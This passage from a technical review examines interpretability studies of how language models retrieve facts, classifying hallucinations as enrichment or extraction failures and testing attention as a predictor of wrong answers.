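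To find its source, they set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP sublayers at the last subject token to zero and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Zeroing the early MLP sublayers reduced the rate by about 88%, which would take a rate of 50% to 6%. Doing the same to attention sublayers reduced it by less than 30%. This supports the view of Meng and colleagues that MLPs supply facts about the subject, but it suggests that much of this happens in lower layers than they proposed.

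The attributes rate measures association rather than knowledge, because a word counts if it appears in a paragraph that mentions the subject, whether or not it says anything true about it. A state full of related words could lead to the right answer or to a plausible wrong one. The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole increase.

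Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how few layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have to process a name before the model can give one particular fact about it. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's representation through only a few chosen layers. In the layers between, they filled the positions of her name with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", the skipped layers were unnecessary. Their search for the necessary layers starts at the embeddings and skips as many layers as it can at each step. In the paper's illustrative example, layers 4 and 8 are enough.

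For most facts, the search ended with several non-adjacent layers. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that worked, usually deeper and longer. Hochman and colleagues suggest this helps explain why the best layers for editing a fact don't match the traced ones, since an edit can succeed at any stage the computation has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored. The alternative sets show what the model can do under intervention, but it may never use them in a normal run.

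The roles of MLPs and attention may also vary between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated both causal tracing and the cancelling experiment on 100 correctly answered prompts per model. In GPT and Llama models, early MLPs played the same role as in earlier work. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention at the last subject token mattered more.

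Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store facts largely in early attention layers, but a simpler possibility is that the models need those layers to assemble names. The last token of a name can only be combined with the earlier ones through attention. If the model can't combine them, it can't retrieve anything about the person, even if all the facts are in the MLPs. The results also conflict in part. Holding the early attention outputs at their corrupted values barely reduced the effect of restoring a clean state, while setting them to zero did a lot of damage. Choe and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the first method. In the tracing study described earlier, Park and Jo found that the early site in a Qwen2.5 model was mainly in the MLPs.

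### Extraction: how one fact gets selected

When the answer position attends to the subject, the state at the subject position is already related to dozens of words, and the model has to produce one. Geva and colleagues hypothesised that attention selects the requested fact as it moves information to the answer position. To test this, they took the vector that each attention sublayer adds at the answer position and applied the logit lens to it alone. They counted an extraction event when the vector's top token matched the model's final prediction. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with such an event in at least one layer.

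| What the answer position cannot attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Last subject token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All non-subject tokens | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Everything except the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Extraction events occurred mostly in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject had also done the most damage. MLP sublayers at the answer position also produced these events, but for fewer prompts (31.3% in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J).

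Geva and colleagues conclude from the GPT-2 XL results that the critical information is centred on the last subject token and the answer position. In that model, the rate is higher when only those two positions are left open than when the subject tokens or the non-subject tokens are blocked. The evidence is weaker in GPT-J, where the rate is 34.8% with only those two positions open, compared with 45.6% when all non-subject tokens are blocked. Some of these knockouts also block the first token, so they aren't fully comparable.

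The attention head's matrices do more than pass on the strongest word in the subject's state. Geva and colleagues looked up the answer's rank in that state at each extraction event. It ranked about 1,000th on average, while by definition it ranked first in the attention output.

Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers gave later attention sublayers the subject's states from early layers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Using early states from the other positions lowered it less. The relation tokens seem to need very little processing before they can be used, which fits with their information arriving first.

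Some attention heads contain facts in their weights. Multiplying a token's embedding by a head's value and output matrices and comparing the result with the vocabulary shows which words the head would promote if it attended to that token. For "iPod", one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL promotes "Apple". Geva and colleagues found a head with the relevant pairing for 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these pairings were spread over 150 heads. So facts aren't confined to the MLPs, although this check only approximates what a head does with an enriched state, because it uses plain embeddings.

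In the resulting account, early layers enrich the subject, the relation reaches the answer position, and attention then uses the relation to extract the matching fact from the subject. The third step is the least certain, because about 30% of prompts still have an extraction event when the answer position can't attend to the subject at all. The model must therefore have other ways of reaching the answer.

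### Several heads adding partial evidence

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined individual heads and found several such ways. They used 106 prompts about ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly with the open model Pythia-2.8b. Their method, direct logit attribution, multiplies each component's output by the unembedding matrix to show how much it adds to the logit of an answer such as "Italy". Since a head's output is a weighted sum over token positions, they could also measure separately how much of its contribution came from the subject and how much from the relation.

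They classified a head as a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution to the correct answer came from the subject's tokens as from the relation's tokens. A subject head might promote "Italy" and "Rome" when it attends to "Colosseum". A relation head has the opposite ratio. It attends to "country of" and promotes many countries, largely regardless of which building the prompt is about. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. The MLP sublayers at the answer position also promote many countries without favouring the correct one.

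The subject heads promote things connected with the Colosseum, while the relation heads and MLPs promote countries. "Italy" gets support from both sides, so no single group has to identify it. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a test for divisibility by 6. Each number starts with a score of −1.5, gains 1 if it is even, and gains 1 if it is divisible by 3. The total is 0.5 for 6, −0.5 for 4 or 9, and −1.5 for 5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, though neither rule tests for divisibility by 6.

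Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered that logit. To check that each group mattered, Chughtai and colleagues removed its direct contribution to the logits and measured the increase in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. They removed only the direct contribution because later components often compensate when a whole component is removed.

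| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays in the league called the | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

For sports, the original loss of 0.68 corresponds to a probability of about 51%. Removing the subject heads would lower this to about 45%, and removing the relation heads would lower it to about 9%. For macronutrients, the subject heads matter far more than the relation heads. The relative importance of the two clearly depends on the relation, but the individual figures are rough because each relation has only 6 to 15 subjects.

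Chughtai and colleagues disagree with Geva and colleagues about how the model ignores irrelevant facts. Geva and colleagues describe the relation as a query that selects the right fact from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found that subject heads often extract facts irrelevant to the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". They found only a handful of heads that attended to the subject more when the relation matched the kind of fact those heads extract, and all of them extract facts about countries. The wrong facts are outscored mainly because no other component promotes them.

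The two sets of measurements are compatible, however, because an extraction event concerns a whole attention sublayer, which adds up the outputs of all its heads. "Italy" can be the top token of that sum even if one head promotes Roman things and another promotes countries. The 68.2% figure therefore doesn't show that any single head selected the answer.

More recent work gives some support to selection. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, asked Qwen-2.5-3B questions such as which continent Kenya is in. They compared the hidden states at the end of the question for two countries and removed the part of the difference that encoded the continents themselves. Reversing the rest of the difference changed both the answer and the information about continents that formed in later layers. The state therefore contained something that guided retrieval before the answer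 was complete. In a related test with two countries per question, the stages partly overlapped in Gemma, and Llama showed no sustained effect of this kind. Wei and colleagues varied the country, which is the subject, so the test bears only indirectly on whether the relation acts as a query.

Chughtai and colleagues also found a clear case of leakage in the larger Pythia-6.9b. One head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation tokens. When they blocked the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player. Information about the athlete had evidently moved to the word "sport", where the head read it. In such a model, blocking only the direct path from subject to answer position underestimates how much the answer depends on the subject.

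### Models without attention

Mamba is a family of language models without attention. Each layer keeps a running state that it updates token by token, so information from "Music" reaches "by" only to the extent that it survives the updates in between. The output at one position can still be written as a weighted sum over earlier positions. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, used this sum to set the weight between two chosen positions to zero. They tested several Mamba models and GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models in the comparison completed correctly.

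Blocking attention from the subject to the answer position lowered the probability of the answer in every model, always in layers somewhat past the middle. Llama 3 and Mistral models showed the same pattern. Mamba did too, although it has no softmax to raise the weights of the remaining sources after a knockout, so the subject effect in ordinary transformers is unlikely to be merely a product of rescaled weights.

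The layers in which the relation tokens matter are less consistent across models. GPT-2 depends on these tokens mostly in very early layers, and Mamba models in later ones. The Mamba models also lack the strong first-token effect. In two of the models, blocking the answer position's own contribution in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct token to nearly 1. Endy and colleagues call this result surprising and leave its explanation to future work.

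The diffusion model LLaDA also transfers information about the subject late. Guo and colleagues restored hidden states at the subject and at the masked answer position. Through most of the network, only restoring the subject helped. The effect shifted to the answer position in layers 25 to 28, a narrower band than in the knockout results for GPT-2.

### Models that answer in many languages

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) ran knockouts on the decoder-only models XGLM and EuroLLM and on mT5, which processes the prompt with a separate encoder. Their prompts covered languages as different as Spanish, Vietnamese, Turkish and Arabic. As in GPT-2, blocking the answer position's attention to the subject hurt recall most in later layers, and the pattern was similar across languages. But information about the relation did not all arrive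 before information about the subject. In XGLM, blocking attention to the non-subject tokens, which carry the relation, hurt recall most in early layers but still had an effect through the last layers. In EuroLLM and mT5, the effect peaked once in early layers and again in late ones.

Knockouts can't separate the relation from everything else in those tokens, including the language of the prompt. Fierro and colleagues therefore used activation patching. They saved the hidden state at the end of "The capital of France is" and inserted it into a run on "The language spoken in Germany is". If the model then answers "Berlin", the inserted state contained the request for a capital but not yet an answer, and the model applied that request to Germany. If it answers "Paris", the state already contained the answer. States from middle layers often led to "Berlin", and states from later layers to "Paris".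 This is more direct evidence than the knockouts that the relation reaches the answer position before the fact does.

Patching between languages showed that in the decoder-only models XGLM and EuroLLM, the answer position first receives the relation and then, separately, the language to answer in. In mT5, both arrive at about the same time. The final extraction step also differed from GPT-2's. In most languages, the MLPs in the two decoder-only models often promoted the answer when no earlier attention sublayer had, though attention dominated in English.

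In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also studied wrong answers. They used the logit lens to test Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in six languages. At layer 16, a word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top token at the answer position for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.65% of prompts in the other languages. When the model answered a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer typically became the top token around layer 21, and the Japanese answer replaced it in the last layers.

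The model got only 21.3% of the answers right. In 21.7% of the failures, the correct answer appeared midway in English, but the model never converted it into the language of the prompt. In the other 78.3%, the correct answer never became the top prediction, even in English. Lu and colleagues corrected some of the conversion failures by adding, late in the network, a vector that represents the difference between translating and recalling. This raised the rate of successful conversion from 39.56% to 67.74%.

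## Two faults in recall that produce wrong answers

Most of the experiments described so far examine facts that the model gets right. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied wrong answers in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. If a model first enriches the subject and then extracts the requested fact, either step could fail. Yu and colleagues call it an enrichment failure when the right object never appears among the attributes the model gathers at the subject, and an extraction failure when the object appears there but the model gives a different answer.

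### Sorting the errors

The prompts come from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written wordings for each relation. Each prompt is a cloze query, a sentence with the end missing, such as "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is" (Dutch). Yu and colleagues kept only relations where each subject has one correct object, leaving about 80,000 queries. They ran these on the chat version of Meta's Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J.

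To sort an error, they took the output of each MLP sublayer at the last subject token, applied the logit lens, and looked up the rank of the true object $o$ among all tokens in the vocabulary $V$. What counts is the best rank in any layer:

$$\rho^* = \min_{\ell}\ \mathrm{rank}_{\ell}(o)$$

If $\rho^*$ is greater than 1% of the vocabulary size, the error is an enrichment failure. Otherwise it is an extraction failure. The cut-off is rank 320 for Llama-2 and rank 502 for the other two models.

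Two of Llama-2's errors illustrate the rule. Given "Mantecadas, that was created in", the model answered "Japan", although mantecadas are Spanish pastries. "Spain" was not among the top 320 tokens in any of the 32 layers, so this is an enrichment failure. Given "Anti Cimex, developed in", it answered "France" for a Swedish pest control company. "Sweden" reached the top 320 in at least one layer, so this is an extraction failure.

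| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries used | 50,682 | 41,387 | 32,477 |
| Answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment failures (share of errors) | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction failures (share of errors) | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has so many enrichment failures because it encodes less world knowledge than more recent models. That is hard to reconcile with the second row. GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B are about the same size, were trained on the same text (the Pile), and answer about a quarter of their queries correctly. It would be odd if missing knowledge explained two thirds of GPT-J's errors but less than a third of Pythia's. The lens may instead work less well on GPT-J's MLP outputs.

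### What the 1% rule can and can't detect

The cut-off has some support, because the true object passes it for the vast majority of correctly answered queries. But 1% is a choice, and a different cut-off would move errors from one group to the other. In GPT-2 XL, the answers that attention extracted had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's state, so they would typically fail the 1% test. This comparison is inexact, because Geva and colleagues looked at whole hidden states and a few very poor ranks can distort an average. Still, a model can apparently extract an object that the lens ranks low.

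The rule also gives the object many chances to pass. If its rank were random and independent in each of 32 layers, it would reach the top 1% at least once in more than a quarter of cases. On that crude assumption, the 22.1% for Llama-2 would correspond to a true share of about 30%. Real ranks are neither random nor independent, and the error could be larger. If the state at "Anti Cimex" promotes the names of many countries, "Sweden" will pass along with them, even if the model has retrieved nothing about where the company comes from. The paper doesn't check how often an unrelated country passes, which would be a useful control.

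The logit lens adds its own errors, especially in the early layers, where much of the enrichment happens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens is biased toward some tokens by 4 to 5 bits relative to the model's final output. In more than half of the layers of two other models, the lens's top token is often the input token.

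In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) compared the logit lens with the tuned lens on Pythia 6.9B itself. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer so that the result resembles the model's final prediction. After the first layer, its top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases. The logit lens mostly gave tokens from outside the 1,000 most common, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its inability to decode early layers. Both comparisons concern whole hidden states rather than MLP outputs, so we can't tell from them how many errors Yu and colleagues misclassified. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the tuned lens for future work.

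The number of queries also overstates the amount of evidence. Because of the causal mask, all wordings that begin with the same subject have the same $\rho^*$, so together they test the enrichment step only once.

### Which answers counted as errors

Yu and colleagues treated the most probable capitalised token as the model's answer, and counted it as correct if the true object began with it. They dropped a query only if none of the model's 50 most likely tokens was capitalised, which removed between about a third and 60% of the queries, depending on the model. For the rest, the token they scored may not have been the one the model would have produced, so a model that would have continued with "a small town" could be recorded as answering "France".

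Some of the errors also look like answers to a different question. For "Korrespodent is formed in" (apparently the Ukrainian magazine *Korrespondent*), the expected answer was "Ukraine" and Llama-2's was "April". The paper's main illustration of an enrichment failure is a band that "was formed in December". A month is a valid continuation of "formed in", though Yu and colleagues describe such answers as often nonsensical. If the model treated the prompt as a request for a date, its failure to answer "Ukraine" is little evidence of whether it had stored that fact. Gupta and colleagues had the same problem with prompts like "The capital of USA is", which a model can continue with "the best city in the world". They used another model to separate wrong facts from continuations that stated no such fact.

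Scoring only the first token is easier to defend. According to *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), many errors that models make without access to sources come from a wrong first token, and the model completes the answer correctly when given the right one. The right first token gives away part of the answer, though, so completing the answer from it is weaker evidence of knowledge than producing the whole answer unaided.

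### Causal tracing in reverse

To find out which components produce the errors, Yu and colleagues turned causal tracing around. The model starts with a wrong answer $o'$ instead of a correct one, noise weakens it, and the researchers look for components that bring it back. The measure is the log ratio of the two probabilities:

$$R = \log \frac{P(o')}{P(o)}$$

If "France" has a probability of 0.30 and "Sweden" 0.03, $R$ is about 2.3. A positive value means that the model prefers the wrong answer. Each test takes three runs:

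1. Run the prompt unchanged, save the outputs of all components, and compute $R$.
2. Add noise to the subject's embeddings and compute the new ratio $R'$. Keep only noise that makes the model prefer the true answer.
3. Run the prompt with the same noise, but give one component the output it had in the unchanged run, and compute $R''$.

MLP sublayers in lower layers at the last subject token had the largest effects in enrichment failures, while attention sublayers in upper layers at the answer position had the largest effects in extraction failures. The pattern was similar in all three models.

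The published condition for keeping noise, $R' < 1$, doesn't match its description, because preferring the true answer requires $R' < 0$. At $R' = 1$, the wrong answer is still about 2.7 times as likely as the true one. A threshold of 1 would be right for the ratio itself, without the logarithm. The paper's appendix describes a looser condition, under which any noise that lowered $R$ qualified. About 71% of the noise samples lowered it, from 11.7 to 2.3 on average. Among these, the wrong answer was typically still around ten times as likely as the true one.

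The formula for the effect also seems to contain a slip. It is printed as $R'' - R$, which compares the patched run with the original one and would normally be negative, but the heat maps show positive values. The first version of the paper, *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), defines the effect as $R'' - R'$, the part of the wrong answer's lead that patching restores. With that definition, the heat maps' scales suggest that no single component restored more than about a fifth of the lead that the noise had removed.

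The tracing results are harder to interpret. Random noise removes information about Anti Cimex but can't add the fact that it is Swedish. The wrong answer, "France", loses its lead because the removed information had favoured it, so a component that restores the lead must have carried information favouring "France". This is a reasonable way to find where a wrong answer comes from, but it doesn't show that the component is broken or that repairing it would produce "Sweden". Showing that would require putting a working component into the failing run, whereas the experiment puts components from the failing run into the noised one.

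The result for enrichment failures shows that, in at least some of these cases, the lower MLPs supply misleading information about the subject, since an MLP that contributed nothing could not bring a wrong answer back. This slightly qualifies Yu and colleagues' description of these failures as cases in which the lower MLPs retrieve no useful information.

The best evidence for two separate faults comes from comparing the two versions of the paper. The first version sorted errors by tracing instead of by the lens. An error counted as early if components in the lower half of the network had the larger effect at the subject, and as late if components in the upper half had the larger effect at the end of the prompt. For Llama-2, 31.9% of 6,097 errors were early and 68.1% late, not far from the later version's 22.1% and 77.9%, although the sets of queries differed. Yu and colleagues then applied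 the lens to these groups. The lower MLPs promoted the true object about as much in late errors as in correct answers, but much less in early errors. So sorting errors by either method predicts the results of the other. This agreement would be unlikely if the two groups were purely a product of one method, but it holds for averages, and any particular error could still be in the wrong group.

The first version also followed a smaller Pythia model through 32 stages of training. The lower MLPs learned to promote the true object at about the same pace for facts the finished model got right and facts it got wrong because of late errors. Attention in the upper layers learned to promote the true object only for the facts the model got right, and only after the lower MLPs had mostly finished learning. This fits the idea that extraction depends on enrichment.

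### Outward signs of each fault

If the two faults are real, they might also be visible without looking at the model's layers. Yu and colleagues compared the errors on several measures, averaged over the three models. One measure, association, is the inner product of the input embeddings of the subject and an object.

| | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|
| Association of subject and true object | 0.47 | 1.17 |
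| Association of subject and wrong object | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Noise samples that fail to make the model prefer the true answer | 86% | 45% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 4.54 | 4.76 |

In extraction failures, the subject is more strongly associated with both objects, and the wrong one has the advantage. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model has a prior tendency to produce the wrong object when given the subject, and fails to overcome it. They report that in many of these errors the model did not use the relation and gave something closely tied to the subject, sometimes the subject itself. But the relation evidently had some influence in at least one of their examples, because the question about Anti Cimex requires a country and "France" is one.

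*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found a purer form of this error in small transformers trained on more facts than they could hold. In 78% to 84% of their errors, the models gave an object that belonged to the right subject but to a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. The researchers had supplied every fact, so they could check this directly, without a lens.

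Extraction failures are also less robust. Noise made the model prefer the true answer in 55% of attempts on extraction failures, compared with 14% on enrichment failures. Yu and colleagues argue that in extraction failures the model has already retrieved the right object and is close to choosing it. They may be right, but noise would have the same effect if it wiped out a strong association with the wrong object.

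Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when they make enrichment failures, but their table shows higher entropy, meaning less certainty, for extraction failures. In the paper's first version, early errors did have higher entropy (4.39, against 4.17 for late ones), so the sentence is probably left over from that version. Since the difference is small and its direction depends on how the errors are sorted, uncertainty isn't a reliable sign of either fault.

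Nor do the traced effects do much to separate wrong answers from right ones. In the first version, a classifier that used such effects in GPT-2 XL detected errors on ParaRel with 70.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The best alternative, which needed no patching, reached 69.9%. (*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* later divided errors differently, by how far the answer relies on the subject.)

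### Missing facts and facts out of reach

Yu and colleagues attribute enrichment failures to a lack of general knowledge about the subject. Their rule can't establish this, because the weights could contain a fact that the MLPs fail to retrieve at the last subject token. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones using only the models' behaviour, which let them include models whose internals are not public.

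The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the object. A model counted as having encoded a fact if it could usually supply the object, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed at the end. It counted as knowing the fact only if it could also answer four questions without the passage, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly.

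The test for knowledge is strict, since a model fails it on one bad question out of four, and a passage of about 100 words may help a model guess. Even so, for facts from Wikipedia, most failures in these models seem to be failures of access. Similarly, most failures in Llama-2 and Pythia are extraction failures, but the two categories are not equivalent. When a model has encoded a fact that never surfaces at the subject, Calderon and colleagues call it a recall failure, while Yu and colleagues call it an enrichment failure.

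### Repairing both steps

Yu and colleagues also used their diagnosis to correct errors. They fine-tuned each model on questions it had answered wrongly, adding two terms to the usual training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} - \sum_{\ell=20}^{25} \log p_m^{\ell}(o) - \sum_{\ell=20}^{25} \log \frac{p_a^{\ell}(o)}{p_a^{\ell}(o')}$$

Here $p_m^{\ell}$ and $p_a^{\ell}$ are the probabilities the logit lens computes from the outputs of the MLP and attention sublayers in layer $\ell$. The first sum rewards MLPs for promoting the true answer, and the second rewards attention for promoting it over the model's earlier wrong answer.

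The questions came from Natural Questions (real Google searches) and TruthfulQA (questions likely to elicit common misconceptions). In each table cell, the first figure is accuracy on rephrased versions of the questions the model had got wrong, and the second is the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct.

| Model and questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|
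| Llama-2, Natural Questions | 41.8% / 82.3% | 47.6% / 95.5% |
| Llama-2, TruthfulQA | 44.1% / 96.5% | 48.2% / 95.6% |
| Pythia, Natural Questions | 37.9% / 89.9% | 46.9% / 92.4% |
| Pythia, TruthfulQA | 34.7% / 96.7% | 45.9% / 93.5% |
| GPT-J, Natural Questions | 34.4% / 86.0% | 43.8% / 89.4% |
| GPT-J, TruthfulQA | 46.0% / 92.3% | 49.7% / 95.8% |

The added terms corrected 4 to 11 percentage points more errors than ordinary fine-tuning, usually without damaging more correct answers. They also beat the other methods tested in five of the six cases. The exception was Pythia on TruthfulQA, where DoLa, which contrasts later layers with earlier ones and needs no training, corrected 46.6% of errors.

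These scores measure how well a model learned answers it had been given, because the test questions are GPT-4's paraphrases of the training questions. They don't show that the model became less likely to hallucinate about anything else. After eight passes through the training data, every model still got more than half of the paraphrases wrong.

The repair also doesn't closely match the diagnosis. Tracing had implicated MLPs in lower layers, but the training terms act on layers 20 to 25 of networks with 28 or 32 layers. Yu and colleagues chose these layers because, in their reading of the lens results, the sublayers there write the most information about the true answer. Hase and colleagues showed for editing that a change can work well at a layer that tracing doesn't single out, so the repair's success isn't evidence that the fault was in the layers it changed. Yu and colleagues also always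 trained with both terms. A sharper test would apply each term alone to both enrichment and extraction failures. If the two faults are distinct, the MLP term should work best on enrichment failures and the attention term on extraction failures.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to improve recall without diagnosing faults in layers or adding new facts. It uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers it already produces occasionally, which makes those answers more likely. The method works only for facts that the model sometimes gets right.

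## Whether attention to the subject signals a true answer

When a model recalls a fact correctly, attention carries information about the subject to the answer position, so weak attention to the subject might signal a wrong answer. Error detectors built on this idea work better than chance. They do well on errors about subjects the model has learned little about, but badly on errors caused by strong, misleading associations with the subject.

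### Attention as a predictor of correct answers

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, tested three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 on more than 40,000 questions. They describe a question as a set of constraints the answer must meet. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 sets two constraints. A question about a single fact, such as the year a basketball player was born, sets only one, the subject.

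Attention copies vectors from the player's name to the answer position. For the players' birth years, the larger the sum of these vectors' sizes, the more often the model answered correctly. When only the larger of two models got a player's birth year right, it usually also gave relatively more attention to the name.

They then trained a simple classifier, SAT Probe, to predict whether an answer would be correct:

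$$\hat{P}(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w^{\top}A + b)$$

Here $A$ lists the attention weight from the answer position to the subject for every head in every layer, which gives 1,024 numbers in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest. Training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. If the subject has several tokens, the probe uses the largest weight among them. This is often the weight on the last subject token, but for the player Kelly Oubre Jr. most of the attention went to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr."

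The usual score for such detectors is the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the results for Llama-2 70B. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and popularity is the number of Wikipedia and related pages about the subject.

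| Question | Answered correctly | Confidence | Attention | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's birth year | 66% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Football team's founding year | 38% | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Film's director | 86% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Song's performer | 44% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Person's citizenship | 69% | 0.58 | 0.78 | – |
| Person's mother tongue | 46% | 0.82 | 0.98 | – |
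| Organisation's headquarters | 66% | 0.74 | 0.74 | – |

Attention predicts errors about as well as confidence does, and combining the two usually works best. In the two smaller models, the attention weights from the first half of the layers were generally enough to predict errors, so a system could stop early when an answer looked likely to be wrong. The probe can also rate each constraint separately, which a single confidence value can't do.

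A high score doesn't by itself show that more attention means a better answer, because the probe can give any head a negative weight. The probe may also use other information. A person's name often suggests their language, so the probe could reach 0.98 on mother tongues partly by learning which kinds of names the model gets right. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained one probe on all seven question types together, the 70B model's score for songs fell from 0.79 to 0.69. For football teams it fell to 0.71, below the score for popularity.

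Attention to the subject may largely reflect how familiar the subject is. The researchers could predict the popularity of basketball players fairly well from the attention weights alone (a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in every model). They acknowledge that attention doesn't explain all failures, since the model sometimes attended to the subject and still got the answer wrong.

### Training that weakens attention to names

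These results are correlations. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, came closer to a causal test by studying training that changes both attention and accuracy. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on biographies of 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000 and tested it on the other half.

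In some versions of the fine-tuning data, all the questions about one attribute were replaced with questions about people the model had never read about. Replacing the birth-year questions lowered accuracy on the test people's birth years from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on each of the other attributes also fell by at least half when its questions were replaced. The model had read the test people's biographies, and the test questions had the same format as the training questions, so missing knowledge and unfamiliar wording don't explain the drop. Accuracy on real questions about Wikipedia entities also fell, from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

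As the share of unknown people in the training data rose, accuracy fell, and so did attention to names in the model's middle and upper layers. A small number of unknown people did much more damage when the data contained no known people for the same attribute. Larger models had the same problem. In Qwen2.5-32B, for example, accuracy on the affected attribute fell by about 74% of its original value.

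One plausible explanation is that the model has no information about an unknown name, so training pushes it to answer from the rest of the question. Consistent with this, a model trained on a reasoning task about unknown people lost 16.6% of its accuracy on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, compared with 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

To test whether the change in attention causes the errors, Dang and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention sublayers. The model then made far fewer errors on the affected attribute and on the Wikipedia questions. This suggests that changes in attention contribute to the errors, but it doesn't show that the attention weight on names is responsible. On the Wikipedia questions, attention to names fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy improved.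 The penalty limits changes to the sublayers' entire output, so the benefit could come from any part of it.

The researchers also found a repair, which they call KnownPatch. They trained the model mostly on questions about unknown people and put some questions about known people at the end. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known people, and attention to names also recovered. The same data in random order worked less well. Even 5% helped. The repair also improved answers about attributes that the known examples didn't cover, so it must do more than remind the model of particular facts. Because accuracy and attention recovered together, the experiment can't show which drove the other.

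### Wrong answers that depend on the subject

A model can also draw heavily on what it has learned about the subject and still be wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which often occur together in training text, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". (The paper also says that the same association leads to the correct answer that Obama studied in Chicago, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago.) By contrast, a model that knows nothing about someone named Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland.

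To tell such errors apart, the researchers put 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens, as in the knockout experiments, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens in the normal run, $Q$ gives them with the subject blocked, and $M$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

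$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t P(t)\log_2\frac{P(t)}{M(t)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t Q(t)\log_2\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}$$

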